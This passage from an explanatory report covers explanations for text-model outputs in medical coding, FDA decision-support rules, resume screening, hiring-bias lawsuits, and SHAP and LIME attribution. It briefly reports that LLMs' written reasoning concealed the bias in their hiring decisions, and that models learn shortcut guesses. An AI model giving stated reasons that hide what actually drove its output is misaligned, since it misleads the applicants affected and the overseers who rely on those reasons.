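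The codes were less reliable than the quotations. When the LLM could choose from all 70,000 codes, about 57 per cent of the codes it proposed on MDACE were right, and it found about 57 per cent of the codes it should have found. This was slightly better than the earlier systems in the comparison, and well ahead of two that used GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025. A coder would still have to reject about four in ten proposed codes. She would also have to read the note to find the missing codes, because the system gives no evidence for codes it doesn't propose.

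When Zhang and colleagues trained the LLM on the complete documents alone, making it write the evidence first raised its overall score, which combines the two percentages above, from 36.8 to 43.9. The score probably rose because the model learned from the evidence which of 2,000 words mattered for each code. Practitioners, by contrast, often report that explainability reduces accuracy.

None of this proves that the quotations are faithful. The LLM writes the quotation before the code, so the quotation can influence the code, but the whole note is still part of the input and may influence the code more. Overlap with a coder's choice measures plausibility. A developer could test faithfulness with a deletion check like the one proposed for the bank's network, but would have to delete every mention of the disease, because a doctor may write "HTN" in the history, the drug list and the plan.

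Evidence also helps developers detect when a model is guessing. Many researchers train their models on MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of American hospital records that includes discharge summaries. The hospital's coders worked from the full chart, so many codes have no support in the text that the model sees. A model trained on these records learns to guess. It might add a code for kidney disease to any note from a certain ward, a shortcut like the watermark on the horse pictures. Asking for the supporting sentence would expose the shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues used an LLM to collect evidence from these records, they let it answer "No Evidence Found" so that it would not have to invent a reason for a code that the summary did not support.

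Quotations work less well for summaries. If an LLM condenses ten years of Mrs Hale's records into one page and links each statement to its source, a doctor can check what the summary says, but the links won't show her what it left out, such as a penicillin allergy. Researchers can count omissions in medical coding because coders have listed the right codes. Few records come with a list of everything a good summary should mention, and different doctors would need different lists. Requiring the LLM to fill in a heading such as "Allergies", even with "none found", would expose some omissions that links cannot.

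### When a reviewable basis keeps software out of device regulation

American law makes a doctor's ability to check software matter to the company that sells it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps with diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some of this software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

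1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a discharge summary or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

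Text systems often meet the first two conditions easily, so much depends on the fourth. A company that cannot meet it may still sell its product, but as a device, which can mean getting FDA clearance or approval first. Explainability is therefore a condition only of release without regulation as a device, which gives companies a commercial reason to provide it.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and list the medical information the software needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether they represent her patients. The output should show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

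For Mrs Hale, the readmission system could show the two creatinine values with their dates, a warning that it found no result from before her illness, and a note that the supplier had tested it on only 40 similar patients. The doctor could then form her own view without knowing anything about the network's internal calculations. The FDA does want the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it also warns against overloading her with information and suggests putting the most relevant facts first.

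The agency's examples show where it draws the line.

| Software | A device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and identifies the studies that best match the patient | No | The doctor can read the studies and see the basis for the ranking |
| Ranks treatments for depression in a similar way, but without the full studies or the best matches | Yes | The doctor cannot review the basis |
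| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram from the patient's record, having learned from 100,000 cases | Yes | It does not adequately disclose its inputs, details of its data or the variables that mattered most |
| Raises an alarm when the record suggests sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Yes | It gives a specific output, and the doctor has too little time to review it |

An LLM that recommends an antidepressant without citing studies would resemble the second drug-ranking product more than the first. A list of references alone would not be enough either, because the FDA wants the doctor to see which studies best match her patient. The mammogram example shows that a large training set does not make up for hiding the basis for an output.

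A doctor who has to act within minutes has no time to weigh evidence, however clear it is. The FDA therefore treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and says time pressure makes this worse. The guidance does not assume that explanations will always reduce this bias.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth but left open when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA lists software that predicts hospital admissions for heart failure as a device. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, provided the software meets the other conditions.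 Mrs Hale's 30-day readmission score falls between these two examples, and its supplier would have to ask the FDA to be sure whether it would enforce the rules.

The fourth condition has a more basic weakness. The guidance recommends telling doctors which variables mattered, but it does not suggest testing whether those variables drove the output. A supplier could attach a plausible list of variables to an opaque network and present the result as reviewable. A doctor who checked every item on the list could confirm the facts about the patient, but not whether the network used them. The guidance is also not binding, and software that its supplier considers exempt does not go through device review, where someone might ask whether the list is accurate.

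This matters less if the evidence is strong enough to support the decision by itself. A doctor who orders a blood test because of two creatinine values has a good reason, regardless of how the network produced its output. The risk is greater when a score seems to be based on more than the listed facts, since the doctor may follow it because of information she cannot see.

Letting a doctor review the basis for an output does not exempt software from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which considers the product's intended purpose and the harm a wrong output could do. The AI Act's duties on interpretable outputs and human oversight will later apply to high-risk devices as well. An American supplier might therefore explain its product to avoid regulation at home, but still face European regulation that requires it to explain the product.

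### The model cards that hospitals are about to lose

Hospitals decide whether to buy a system well before doctors see any output, and until recently American policy was giving them more information for that decision. The HTI-1 rule covered health-record software with federal certification, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. If the software offered a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, its developer had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, says these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software.

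People call this list a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label in a letter about the planned repeal. A model card is at most a global explanation. The hospital could learn from it that the readmission model was trained mainly on data from younger patients, but not why Mrs Hale's score was 30 per cent.

On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that abolishes the cards and no longer requires developers to apply risk management to predictive tools as a condition of certification. The rule's main effective date is 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties apply until then.

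The cards are part of a wider cut under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule meant to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, down from 34 in the proposal, and revises seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings for the whole rule at about $108 million a year, of which the cards account for only a part.

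According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety.

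The reply is convincing. A doctor at the bedside needs evidence about one patient, and a list of funding sources would only slow her down. A purchasing committee has weeks to read and needs to know whether the supplier tested the product on patients like the hospital's own. ONC judged the cards by how often doctors used them, which is weak evidence of their value to purchasing committees.

Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum for the many tools outside the FDA's device review. This slightly overstates the loss, because a tool that makes recommendations to doctors must still let them review the basis for its recommendations to stay outside device regulation. The FDA's suggestions for doing so cover much of what the cards contained, but they aren't binding and don't extend to software that predicts, for example, which patients will miss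 an appointment.

A hospital can ask for the same information in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and ask again whenever the supplier updates the model. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital might have to accept what it is offered. The blog also recommends that hospitals do their own monitoring of the tools and record how often staff override them.

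Such a record is more useful if it includes the evidence. Suppose the hospital's coders reject 60 of the 200 heart failure codes that the model proposes in a month. That figure shows there is a problem. If the log also keeps the sentences used as evidence, someone may notice that 50 of the 60 begin with "No sign of" or "No history of". The hospital can then tell the supplier what to fix and warn its coders in the meantime.

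### What patients can check

Patients need different explanations from those clinicians need. Before agreeing to a treatment, a patient needs to know why the doctor recommends it, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. If software contributed to the recommendation, a list of the words that most influenced its output would hardly help. The patient might want to know whether the doctor checked the output and whether the software works for people of their age. If the doctor can give no reason beyond the software's score, the patient has good grounds to ask for another opinion.

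The patient is also the best person to check some of the facts. She may never have smoked, and the sentence about cigarettes may belong in another patient's note. A coder can't know this, because the sentence does appear in her record and supports the code. If the hospital showed patients their codes in plain words, with the sentences that support them, some would find mistakes that neither the model nor the coder could have detected.

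The exclusion in American device law covers only software for health care professionals. The FDA regards software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers as a device, however clearly it explains those recommendations. The agency has said it may choose not to regulate some low-risk products under other policies. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance adds nothing new about tools for consumers, although many people now ask LLMs medical questions directly.

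The rights to an explanation in European law help patients less than they help borrowers. Article 86 of the AI Act covers uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical-device software. The GDPR right seldom applies because a doctor is normally involved in treatment decisions. In most cases, Mrs Hale would therefore have to rely on the doctor's ordinary duty to explain the treatment.

Patients most need a formal explanation when an insurer refuses to pay, because none of their doctors made the decision. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and human review raised the share to 84 per cent. Reviewers therefore approved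 about 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not.

This does not prove that the AI was wrong in all those cases, since a cautious system would pass every doubtful request to a person. But the suppliers earn part of their fee from savings on refused treatment, which gives them a reason to let doubtful requests fail. In the first three months, Medicare also demanded corrections from four of its six suppliers over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals. Even if a patient's refusal letter gave a specific and clear reason, she could not have known any of this, or how often human reviewers rejected such reasons.

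## Resume matching: reasons for recruiters, applicants and courts

A rejected job applicant may hear nothing useful, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses to pay usually gets a letter with a reason. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) quotes a job seeker who took vague rejections as a sign that the employer had wanted an internal candidate all along.

Suppose a recruiter with four hundred resumes needs a payroll manager with at least five years' experience. One applicant, Dana Reyes, has five and a half, but the matching software ranks her 31st and the recruiter reads only the first twenty.

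### From resume to shortlist

A matching system usually parses each resume, represents it and the job advert as numbers, scores the fit, ranks the applicants and drops those below a cutoff. An LLM can do most of this in a single step, which makes it harder to tell where a mistake occurred.

The software first parses the resume, extracting jobs, dates and skills from the text. Reyes gave the dates of her last job as "Sept 16 – Mar 22", meaning September 2016 to March 2022. The parser reads 16 and 22 as days of the month and records a job of about six months. Neither Reyes nor the recruiter sees this record.

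**Representing.** Older systems count the words that a resume and an advert share. The advert says "payroll" and Reyes wrote "salary administration", so she would get no credit for it. Newer systems use a language model to turn each document into an embedding, a long row of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. A common way to compare two rows is cosine similarity:

similarity = (r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ + …) / (length of r × length of a)

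The r's are the resume's numbers, the a's are the advert's, and the length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the advert were (3, 4) and a resume (4, 3), both lengths would be 5 and the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. A resume at (5, 0) would score 0.60.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single number stands for payroll or anything else a recruiter could name. Together, they may reflect that salary administration is payroll work, but they can also reflect that Reyes captained a women's rowing team, which is a proxy for her sex (a detail that indicates it without stating it).

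One response is to show users evidence for a match besides the embedding. The system in *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI* (2026) lists shared keywords, matches in industry or seniority, and filters such as "remote" or "junior". It also indicates whether a result depends mainly on shared words, similar meaning or a second neural ranking. According to the paper, this does not fully interpret the embedding. Reyes could learn that similar meaning had helped her, but not which of her phrases had resembled which parts of the job posting.

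Many systems combine similarity with other measures when they score applicants. *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), an article by the law firm Fox Rothschild about a lawsuit against the hiring software company Eightfold, describes the company's score as including skill overlap, career progression, seniority, "hireability" and comparisons with high-performing employees. The comparison with high performers can repeat old hiring patterns. If a firm's most successful payroll managers are men who never took a career break, the score may reward applicants for not having taken one.

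The labels used to train a matching system can also be wrong. Schellingerhout (2024) points out in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* that recruiters often label matches by hand, so the labels are not objective truths. A model that reproduces them perfectly will reproduce the recruiters' misjudgements.

An applicant's rank can depend on who else applied, even when it should not. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) found the attraction effect, a bias long known in human recruiters, in the LLMs it tested. Suppose Reyes has more experience than a rival, the rival has better qualifications, and the two seem equally suitable. A third person then applies who resembles the rival but is slightly worse in every respect. Nobody would hire this person, but the comparison makes the rival look better. Because the cause is in another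 person's application, no explanation based on Reyes's resume alone could reveal it.

The recruiter will never notice the misread date in the 31st resume because she does not open it. She could read 20 of the 380 rejected resumes, chosen at random. If 5 per cent of all the rejected resumes deserved a place on the shortlist, she would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

### What recruiters, companies and applicants ask for

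Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives. They worked with Randstad, the largest recruitment agency in the Netherlands. Each participant saw a match explained with a short text, a bar chart of influential features, and a graph linking the candidate to the vacancy through related jobs.

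The recruiters preferred text, partly because they could reuse it to persuade a candidate or a company. They disagreed about length, as one wanted plenty to talk about and the other wanted about three short paragraphs. Both wanted possible deal-breakers, such as commuting time and minimum requirements, at the top. They said they would still read the resume and the vacancy themselves, but a sensible explanation would move a candidate to the top of their list.

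The company representatives preferred the graph, which they could take in at a glance once they knew how to read it. They also thought the bar chart could help them check that the model had ignored irrelevant details. An employer would need to show something similar in a discrimination case.

The candidates wanted a brief, simple text. They found the bar chart almost useless because it rated vacancies and people they did not know. They suggested rating their own skills instead. They also wondered why the system had left out other vacancies that looked relevant.

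A study of six people can't establish what whole professions prefer. It also used examples chosen because they looked sensible and text that ChatGPT wrote from the graph, so it addresses how explanations are presented rather than whether they are faithful.

Rejected applicants also want to know what to correct. Bhattacharya and Verbert designed a system with four job seekers and tested it with twenty others. The first four wanted a score with the reasons behind it, specific changes to make to their resumes, and feedback that was not always positive. One had failed three times to get a manager's job because a recruiter saw no experience of managing people. The applicant had managed people as a "senior staff engineer", but the recruiter did not understand the title. People can miss synonyms just as software does, and a stated reason would have let the applicant correct the misunderstanding.

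The system has one LLM agent that scores an application as a recruiter would, another that gives encouragement and a third that settles their disagreements. The twenty testers rated it as significantly more actionable, trustworthy and fair than traditional hiring, but this is a weak comparison because traditional hiring often gives applicants no reasons. The agents also explain their own score, not the employer's. Even if they read Reyes's dates correctly and told her that she was an excellent match, she still wouldn't know why she was rejected.

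### Real explanations against random ones

People can also like an explanation without benefiting from it. *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) tested this with ten candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives. Each participant chose the best match from five recommendations, once with real explanations from the model and once with random ones. The order varied so that practice would not favour either kind.

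The real explanations did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. Ratings of trust, usefulness and transparency were somewhat higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. In his later summary, Schellingerhout says that correctness went down with the real explanations. He thinks people mostly relied on their own reasoning, and that random explanations caused less friction because they rarely contradicted that reasoning clearly. Readers also easily missed the difference between the words "somewhat" and "strongly".

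The experiment was small and could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also acted on behalf of imaginary people and companies, using resumes that ChatGPT wrote from lists of jobs and skills. If recruiters' labels are not objective truths, a participant who departed from the "correct" match may sometimes have chosen well.

The participants did agree that connecting each reason to exact phrases in the resume or vacancy would improve the explanations. Some explanations mentioned experience that was in the database but not in the resume, and people wondered where it had come from. *OKRA* (2025), a paper about a matching system from the same research project, notes that resumes often leave out details for brevity, so a matcher can benefit from additional data. But recruiters can only check that data if they can see its source.

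The same kind of link would have helped Reyes. If the software had shown "Payroll experience: six months" next to "Sept 16 – Mar 22", anyone reading the line could have spotted the error in seconds. For this to work, the recruiter would have to see such lines for rejected applicants too.

### What employers and vendors need

Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to. The employer can normally defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job. It therefore needs to know whether a ranking was influenced by a plausible requirement, such as five years of payroll experience for a payroll manager, or by one that is hard to justify, such as never having taken a career break. But the employer may hesitate to find out, because a record of the answer could become evidence against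 it.

An employer also needs records of the matching features and settings it chose. More than 11,500 organisations use human resources software from Workday, an American company that lets each customer switch on and configure matching features. An employer that cannot say which features it used will struggle to explain a rejection, even with a good technical explanation from the vendor.

Vendors want explanations to help them debug their systems, as the resume-matching engineer described earlier did, and to win customers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Job Recommendation Systems* (Tran, 2023) compared systems built on data from CareerBuilder, a job site. An interpretable model performed about as well as a more complex one. Explanations from the interpretable model and from LIME and SHAP all reflected a bias that Tran traced to the quality of the data, a fault that a vendor would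 want to find before a customer does.

These two purposes can conflict because an engineer wants the explanation that exposes the worst flaw, while a sales team would rather show customers a simple label. Strydom (2026) writes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a resume with those in a job posting and rates the fit as strong, good, fair or low. A recruiter can use a "low" rating immediately, but the rating alone would not reveal that the system had misread a date.

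### Bias in language-model screening

The best-known evidence of bias is Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit of three embedding models. They took more than 500 resumes and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, gave the resumes first names associated with Black or White men or women, and had the models rank the resumes by similarity to each job description. According to *BiasLab* (2026), the models favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

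Each "case" is a statistical comparison between groups, so the figure does not mean that 85 per cent of Black applicants lost a place. The size of the disadvantage could vary between comparisons. Changing only the name on a resume rules out the possibility that one group had better resumes.

Later research found bias in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave LLMs more realistic hiring tasks, with details about the company and instructions to be selective. The models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. They could also infer race from clues such as the college an applicant had attended. An employer therefore cannot assume that its model has the bias found in another, and would have to test each model in its intended setting.

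*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) compared a resume with versions that also mentioned disability-related achievements, such as an award. The additions should have helped, but GPT-4 ranked the enhanced resume first in only about a quarter of the trials. In explaining its rankings, it described a resume with an autism leadership award as placing less emphasis on leadership.

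*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard that employers often cite, which is that a person makes the final decision. In the experiment, 528 people chose between applicants for 16 occupations. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that preferred applicants of a particular race. According to *BiasLab*, people without AI help chose applicants from each group at equal rates, but those who saw biased recommendations picked the favoured applicants up to 90 per cent of the time.

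Ninety per cent is the most extreme result, and an online experiment has no real job at stake. Professional recruiters might resist more. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the resume database themselves produced lists that were fairer to women and men than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results.

The two findings are compatible because the recruiters on the platform searched for candidates themselves, while the people in the experiment started from a machine's suggestion. Human review probably protects applicants better when reviewers form an opinion before they see the score. The recruiter looking for a payroll manager sees the scores first, and she can't correct any bias against the 380 people whose resumes she doesn't read.

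*BiasLab* measured the direction of LLMs' bias on workplace questions and found that their answers uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. A personnel manager who asks an LLM whether to buy a resume screener should therefore not treat the answer as neutral advice.

### Audits and notices

American rules on hiring software mostly require notices, records or statistics, and seldom a reason for an individual rejection.

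| Rule | What it requires | Reason for an individual rejection? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent bias audit within the year before use, a public summary, and advance notice to applicants | No | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Notice that the employer uses AI; no discriminatory effects; no use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups | No | In force since January 2026 |
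| California, civil rights regulations | Discrimination law covers automated tools; employers keep the relevant records for four years | No | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy regulations | Notice before use, a right to opt out with exceptions, and information on request about the logic and the outcome | Yes, if the software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 |

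New York City's audit compares how often a tool selects, or gives high scores to, people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It does not have to cover age or disability, and the law does not require a tool to achieve any particular result. An employer could publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under ordinary discrimination law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation and that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement.

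The notice to New York applicants lists the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Reyes could learn before applying that the tool considers experience, but she would not learn afterwards that it had credited her with six months. Illinois's notice has the same limit.

California's privacy regulations, which cover larger businesses, come closest to giving Reyes what she needs. Much will depend on what counts as replacing a human decision. The recruiter decides which of the first twenty applicants to interview, but nobody considers the other 380, so Reyes could argue that the software made the whole decision in her case.

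PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the demands on employers in the state as increasingly complex. Another bill, SB 947, was awaiting the governor's signature in September 2026, but it covers firing and discipline and would not help applicants. In Connecticut, a law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. The law does not give applicants a right to an explanation, but it does not help an employer to say that it did not understand its own software.

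Federal agencies, by contrast, have become less supportive of applicants' claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the applicants early in the lawsuit against Workday, but later deleted the guidance on AI that it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, which now matter more.

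The AI Act and Colorado's law, described earlier, go further than most of these rules because they provide for explanations of individual decisions.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. The court has not decided whether any discrimination took place.

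The applicants had to show that they could sue Workday, a vendor that did not itself employ or reject anyone. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let them proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Strydom explains that this theory covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria that an employer chose. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

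The applicants won further rulings in 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must also face claims under California law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the judge refused to let the company appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

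Workday responded with two filings on 10 November 2026, asking the judge to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants and to break up the group of 15,000 (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

To belong to the group suing Workday over age discrimination, a person must show that the company's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. That may be true, but rejected applicants can rarely tell whether an employer had turned on an AI feature. Even a plain notice of AI use, which Illinois requires, would have made this easier to settle.

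Statistics have been just as hard to get. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained did not include it. Strydom reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data because the data belong to the employers and Workday is not free to access their accounts.

The company also argues that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm, because most job applications end that way. Finding an effect would require comparing the interview rates of older and younger applicants.

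### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik's lawsuit against Eightfold is about access to data, so they do not need to prove discrimination. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that the company secretly collected often inaccurate information about applicants and scored them from 0 to 5. They argue that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like the reports lenders use.

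If the court agrees, employers would have to tell applicants about the report and get their consent, and applicants could dispute mistakes in it. Before rejecting someone because of the report, an employer would also have to provide a copy, wait a reasonable time and then send a final notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) sets out.

This would help Reyes, who could see the six months in her copy of the report and correct the figure before she lost the job. The right would be less useful for disputing a judgement than for correcting a fact. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says that Eightfold allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". An applicant would probably struggle to find a document that disproves such a label.

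Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants share or customers provide, according to Particle.news' *Job Applicants Sue Eightfold AI Over Secret Hiring Scores, Citing Credit-Reporting Laws*. In April 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Mills still listed the case among current lawsuits in October.

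The case may depend on whether Eightfold only organises what applicants wrote, as a filing system does, or also generates its own inferences and scores. Fox Rothschild considers the argument for treating a tool's output as a consumer report stronger when the tool does the latter. A vendor that only quoted resumes would then face less legal risk.

### Explanations or outcome statistics?

An explanation can reveal discrimination when it includes the discriminatory reason. GPT-4's remark about leadership revealed a stereotype, and a list of influential words would expose a model that marked down resumes containing "women's". But an explanation that shows no bias is weak evidence that the decision was fair. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, the LLMs' written reasoning did not reveal the bias in their decisions.

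Even a completely faithful explanation can hide discrimination, because it covers only one person. Suppose the software rejects every applicant who has had a career break of more than a year, and that six of the 200 men and 30 of the 200 women who applied have had one. All 36 could receive the same true and neutral-sounding reason. The rule removes 15 per cent of the women and 3 per cent of the men, but only someone who counted the rejections by sex would see this.

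Auditors usually express such differences as an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software shortlists 25 of the 200 men and 15 of the 200 women, the rates are 12.5 and 7.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.6. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. But for a single vacancy, a fair system would produce a gap this large by chance roughly one time in ten. If the same rates held across ten similar vacancies, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

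Outcome statistics are therefore necessary for detecting disparate impact, but they require many decisions and data on people's sex, race or age. In the Workday case, the data on age were missing. Outcome statistics also do not identify the cause. The ratio of 0.6 could come from the rule on career breaks, the rowing team or a real difference in experience, and the employer would need explanations or experiments to find out which.

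Swapping names, as Wilson and Caliskan did, avoids some of these problems because it needs no personal data from real applicants and shows that the name itself changed the ranking. But it would miss the rule on career breaks, because the break stays in the resume when the name changes.

None of these tests for discrimination would help Reyes. The parser misreads dates the same way for men and women, so the software could pass every audit and still reject her for a job she was qualified for.

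## How explanations of text models are made, and whether they are faithful

The software that ranked Reyes 31st could have shown a reason for her low score, but its developers would first have had to choose a method for producing one. Two methods can give different reasons for the same score even when both work correctly, so anyone who relies on a reason needs to know what the method measures.

### One resume, eight scores

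Suppose a small neural network scores resumes for a programming job from 0 to 1, and the recruiter reads only those that score at least 0.50. One resume scores 0.45. It contains three phrases that matter: "Python" (P), "career gap" (G) and "team lead" (T). The developers delete the phrases in every combination and score each version.

| Phrases left in | None | P | G | T | P, G | P, T | G, T | All three |
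|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The simplest method removes one phrase at a time from the full resume. Removing "Python" lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.30, so this phrase gets +0.15. "Team lead" gets +0.10 and "career gap" gets −0.25, so the career gap matters most by this method.

The full resume scores 0.15 more than the version with none of the phrases, but the three numbers add up to zero because the phrases interact. "Python" raises the score by 0.20 on its own and by 0.30 next to "team lead", but by only 0.15 when the resume mentions a gap.

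### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the 1950s how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP applies his idea to models by treating the score as the winnings and the words or phrases in the text as the team members. It adds these one at a time and records how much each changes the score. Because the change depends on which ones are already there, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

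| Order of adding | P | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, G, T | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| P, T, G | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| G, P, T | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| G, T, P | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| T, P, G | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| T, G, P | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.192 | −0.158 | +0.117 |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

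Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of phrase i, S is any set of the other phrases, |S| is the number of phrases in S, n is the total number of phrases, and v is the score. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the phrases in S come before i.

Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 0.15, the whole difference between the full resume and the version without the phrases. But "Python" now has the largest value. The two methods give different rankings because removing a phrase shows what would happen if this resume lacked it, while a Shapley value is the phrase's share of the whole difference. An applicant who wants to know why she missed the cut-off needs to know the effect of removing a phrase, so a list headed by "Python" would not help her.

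Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of phrases grows. Three phrases require eight scores, but twenty require more than a million, so SHAP normally estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

### LIME

LIME builds a simple imitation of the model that only has to work for texts close to the one in question. It deletes words at random to make many altered copies, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a formula to the results:

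g = b + w₁P + w₂G + w₃T

Each of P, G and T is 1 if the copy contains its phrase and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses b and the w's to minimize the sum of weight × (model's score − g)², and the w's are the explanation.

The result depends on how quickly a copy's weight falls as phrases are deleted from it, a setting no recruiter would see. If each deletion halves the weight, the eight versions of the resume give about +0.189 for "Python", −0.178 for "career gap" and +0.122 for "team lead". If each deletion cuts the weight to a quarter, they give +0.176, −0.204 and +0.116, so "career gap" replaces "Python" as the main reason.

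The formula is also only approximate. With the halving rule, it gives the full resume 0.47 instead of 0.45. On longer texts, LIME uses a random sample of copies, so two runs can also differ.

### Integrated gradients

Unlike LIME and SHAP, integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. The model turns each word into a row of numbers, and a gradient measures how fast the score changes when one of those numbers changes slightly.

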